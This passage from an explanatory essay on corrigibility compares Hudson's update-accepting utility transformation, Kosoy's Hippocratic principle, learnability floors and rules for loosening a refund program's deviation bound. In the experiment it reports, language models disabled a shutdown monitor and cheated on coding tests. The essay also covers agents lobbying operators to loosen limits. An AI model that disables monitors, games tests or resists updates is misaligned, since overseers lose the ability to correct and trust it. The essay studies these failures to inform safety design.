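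Hudson's alternative works with almost any goal. The designers let the agent refuse updates sent through designated channels without penalty. They then score each action by the return the agent predicts if it takes that action and refuses every update, and add a small bonus for accepting updates. Because the agent considers only this immediate score, it chooses the same actions as before but accepts updates, and it gains nothing by spending effort to block them.

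If the designers treat a change to the bound as an update, the score always assumes that the present bound will stay, so the program gains nothing by persuading the operators to loosen it. Hudson also suggests a variant for updates that would serve the original goal, which scores each action by the better of accepting and refusing the update. Designers shouldn't use this variant for a bound, because it would again give the program a reason to lobby for a looser one.

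Hudson tested the idea by instructing three language models to pursue the transformed goal. The models faced coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time under the ordinary goal and 1.0 per cent under the transformed goal. They still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases, as the theory predicts, because the method makes a system accept correction without improving its original goal.

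The experiment used only instructions, so it doesn't show whether training would instil the goal reliably. The theory also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the agent. Its extension to successors assumes that designers can identify every action that would create an uncorrectable successor.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks an agent's goals in strict order, with deference first, followed by access to the off switch, truthful reports, limited side effects and finally the task. It claims that this guarantees corrigibility even as the agent modifies itself, provided designers can measure each quantity accurately. Truthful reports would be particularly valuable to an authority that decides when to loosen a bound, but truthfulness is difficult to measure.

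### Comparing the system with its user

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed another standard, the Hippocratic principle. It requires that an AI never leave its user much worse off, by the user's own standards, than if the user had handled the task alone. For every time T at which someone might judge the outcome,

E[ max(0, U(T) − A(T)) ] ≤ η,

where U(T) is the expected value if the user acts alone, A(T) is the expected value if the AI acts, and η is a small allowance. The average E runs over the worlds that the AI considers possible.

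Gains in one world can't make up for losses in another. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the user would achieve 0.5 in both. An AI that achieves 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other does better on average, but its average shortfall is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. It therefore breaks the principle if the allowance is 0.05.

A fixed tighten-only bound can violate the principle too, because the user's behaviour changes when circumstances do. Under the recall law, the shop's staff would pay every customer with a recalled product, but a program with a bound of 0.05 can pay at most 14 per cent of them itself.

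The program can always satisfy the principle by handing the task to the user. Within the same bound, it can refer 95 per cent of these customers to staff and refund the other 5 per cent, so every customer gets paid. A tight bound therefore does much less harm when a competent person can take over.

Kosoy also describes how an AI could improve on the user's performance safely. The user regularly reports how likely the task is to succeed or fail over time. The AI then acts for a short period as a quantilizer of the user's policy, choosing actions that should improve the next report. If the user would have a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting the reports during that period, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth has at most a 1 per cent chance. Each period starts from the improved position, so the gains add up, although the risks do too.

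This approach is less restrictive than a tighten-only bound because it compares the AI with a user who can also learn. It allows the AI to continue only when the user's reports are good, and the drawback is that it relies on those reports. An AI that plays chess this way could beat its user, but it would probably lose to an unrestricted program that makes moves the user can't evaluate. Kosoy argues that any form of corrigibility needs an assumption like this, because if designers could have made any mistake at all, they could have made one that destroys corrigibility.

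### Staying open to correction

A system can accept a correction and still fail to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls an agent teachable if, after any permitted series of self-modifications, it can still take in new information from people and act on it. The paper agrees that hard limits on behaviour are necessary but argues that they don't keep an agent teachable.

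The paper supports this with a small test on artificial data. One learner stopped after a fixed amount of training, while another continued for more than twice as long. They reached almost the same accuracy, 0.917 and 0.915. Both then received the same corrective training, which improved the first learner's results on separate correction data by 0.0050 and the second's by 0.0044. This difference is smaller than the reported variation, about 0.004 for one learner and 0.003 for the other, so the evidence is weak.

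The result gives some support for limiting the total amount of training. It doesn't show that a limit on action probabilities would have the same effect, because two systems can behave identically now and respond differently to later training. A system can therefore satisfy a deviation bound exactly while becoming harder to teach.

A tighten-only bound can also block the correction itself. The refund program may correctly interpret an instruction to pay for every recalled product and still be unable to follow it, so it would look to the manager who gave the instruction as if the program can't learn. In a more extreme case, Wang and colleagues prove that some problems an ordinary computer can learn become unlearnable after a switch to a machine with a fixed, finite memory. Designers who restrict what a system can store may therefore damage its ability to learn from them.

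*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* proposes a "learnability floor", which rejects any self-modification that makes the system respond too weakly to correction. The floor could conflict with a deviation bound, since a system with a bound of 0.05 can't pass a test that requires a shift of 0.30. Designers could run the test on an isolated copy without the bound.

The two requirements are compatible if the bound restricts only the changes the system makes on its own. People could then correct the system by supplying a new reference or loosening the bound, as long as the system couldn't do either itself.

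### Three rules and one sequence of events

Who may loosen the bound matters most when evidence is misleading or circumstances change. Suppose three shops run the same refund program under different rules. The first shop only tightens the bound. The second doubles it after any month in which complaints fall. This is a crude version of methods like *ActSafe* (2024), in which the set of policies considered safe grows with data. In the third, only managers can loosen the bound, after checking records that the program can't alter.

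| Event | Tighten only | Loosen on evidence | Loosen by outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program starts work | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A false fraud alarm leads to a cut | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Complaints fall and an audit finds no fraud | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Complaints fall because customers with closed accounts can't complain | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A law requires immediate refunds for recalled products | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10, with a new reference for recalls |

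The third shop's managers make (0, 1, 0) the reference for refund requests on recalled products and set the bound there to zero, so the program always pays. Raising the bound to 0.91 for these requests would also have allowed the new refunds, but it would have let the program close up to 92 per cent of those customers' accounts.

| Final result | Tighten only | Loosen on evidence | Loosen by outside approval |
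|---|---|---|---|
| Highest closure probability on ordinary requests | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Highest expected closure cost per ordinary request | 6 | 21 | 11 |
| Highest share of recalled products refunded at once | 14% | 29% | 100% |

The second shop recovers from the false alarm without anyone's help, but it gives the program more freedom because of the harm the program caused. The program still can't comply with the new law. Complaints would be useful evidence for a manager, but they shouldn't loosen the bound automatically when the program can affect them.

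The choice between the other two rules depends on how reliable the managers are and how much the shop needs large changes. Suppose the managers wrongly approve the rise to 0.20 with probability r, and the program uses its whole allowance to close accounts. Outside approval then costs 5 + 10r more per request in closures than the tighten-only rule. If one request in 100 concerns a recalled product and each illegal refusal costs 1,000, the tighten-only rule costs 8.6 more per request in refusals, so outside approval is better if r is below 0.36. If only one request in 1,000 concerns a recall, the extra cost of refusals falls to 0.86 per request, and the tighten-only rule is better even if the managers never make this mistake.

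If the law also allowed staff to pay the refunds, the program could refer the customers it can't pay, and the tighten-only shop would avoid nearly all of that cost. The robot on the wet ramp has no time to ask anyone, so its designers need to give it enough freedom before it starts to slide.
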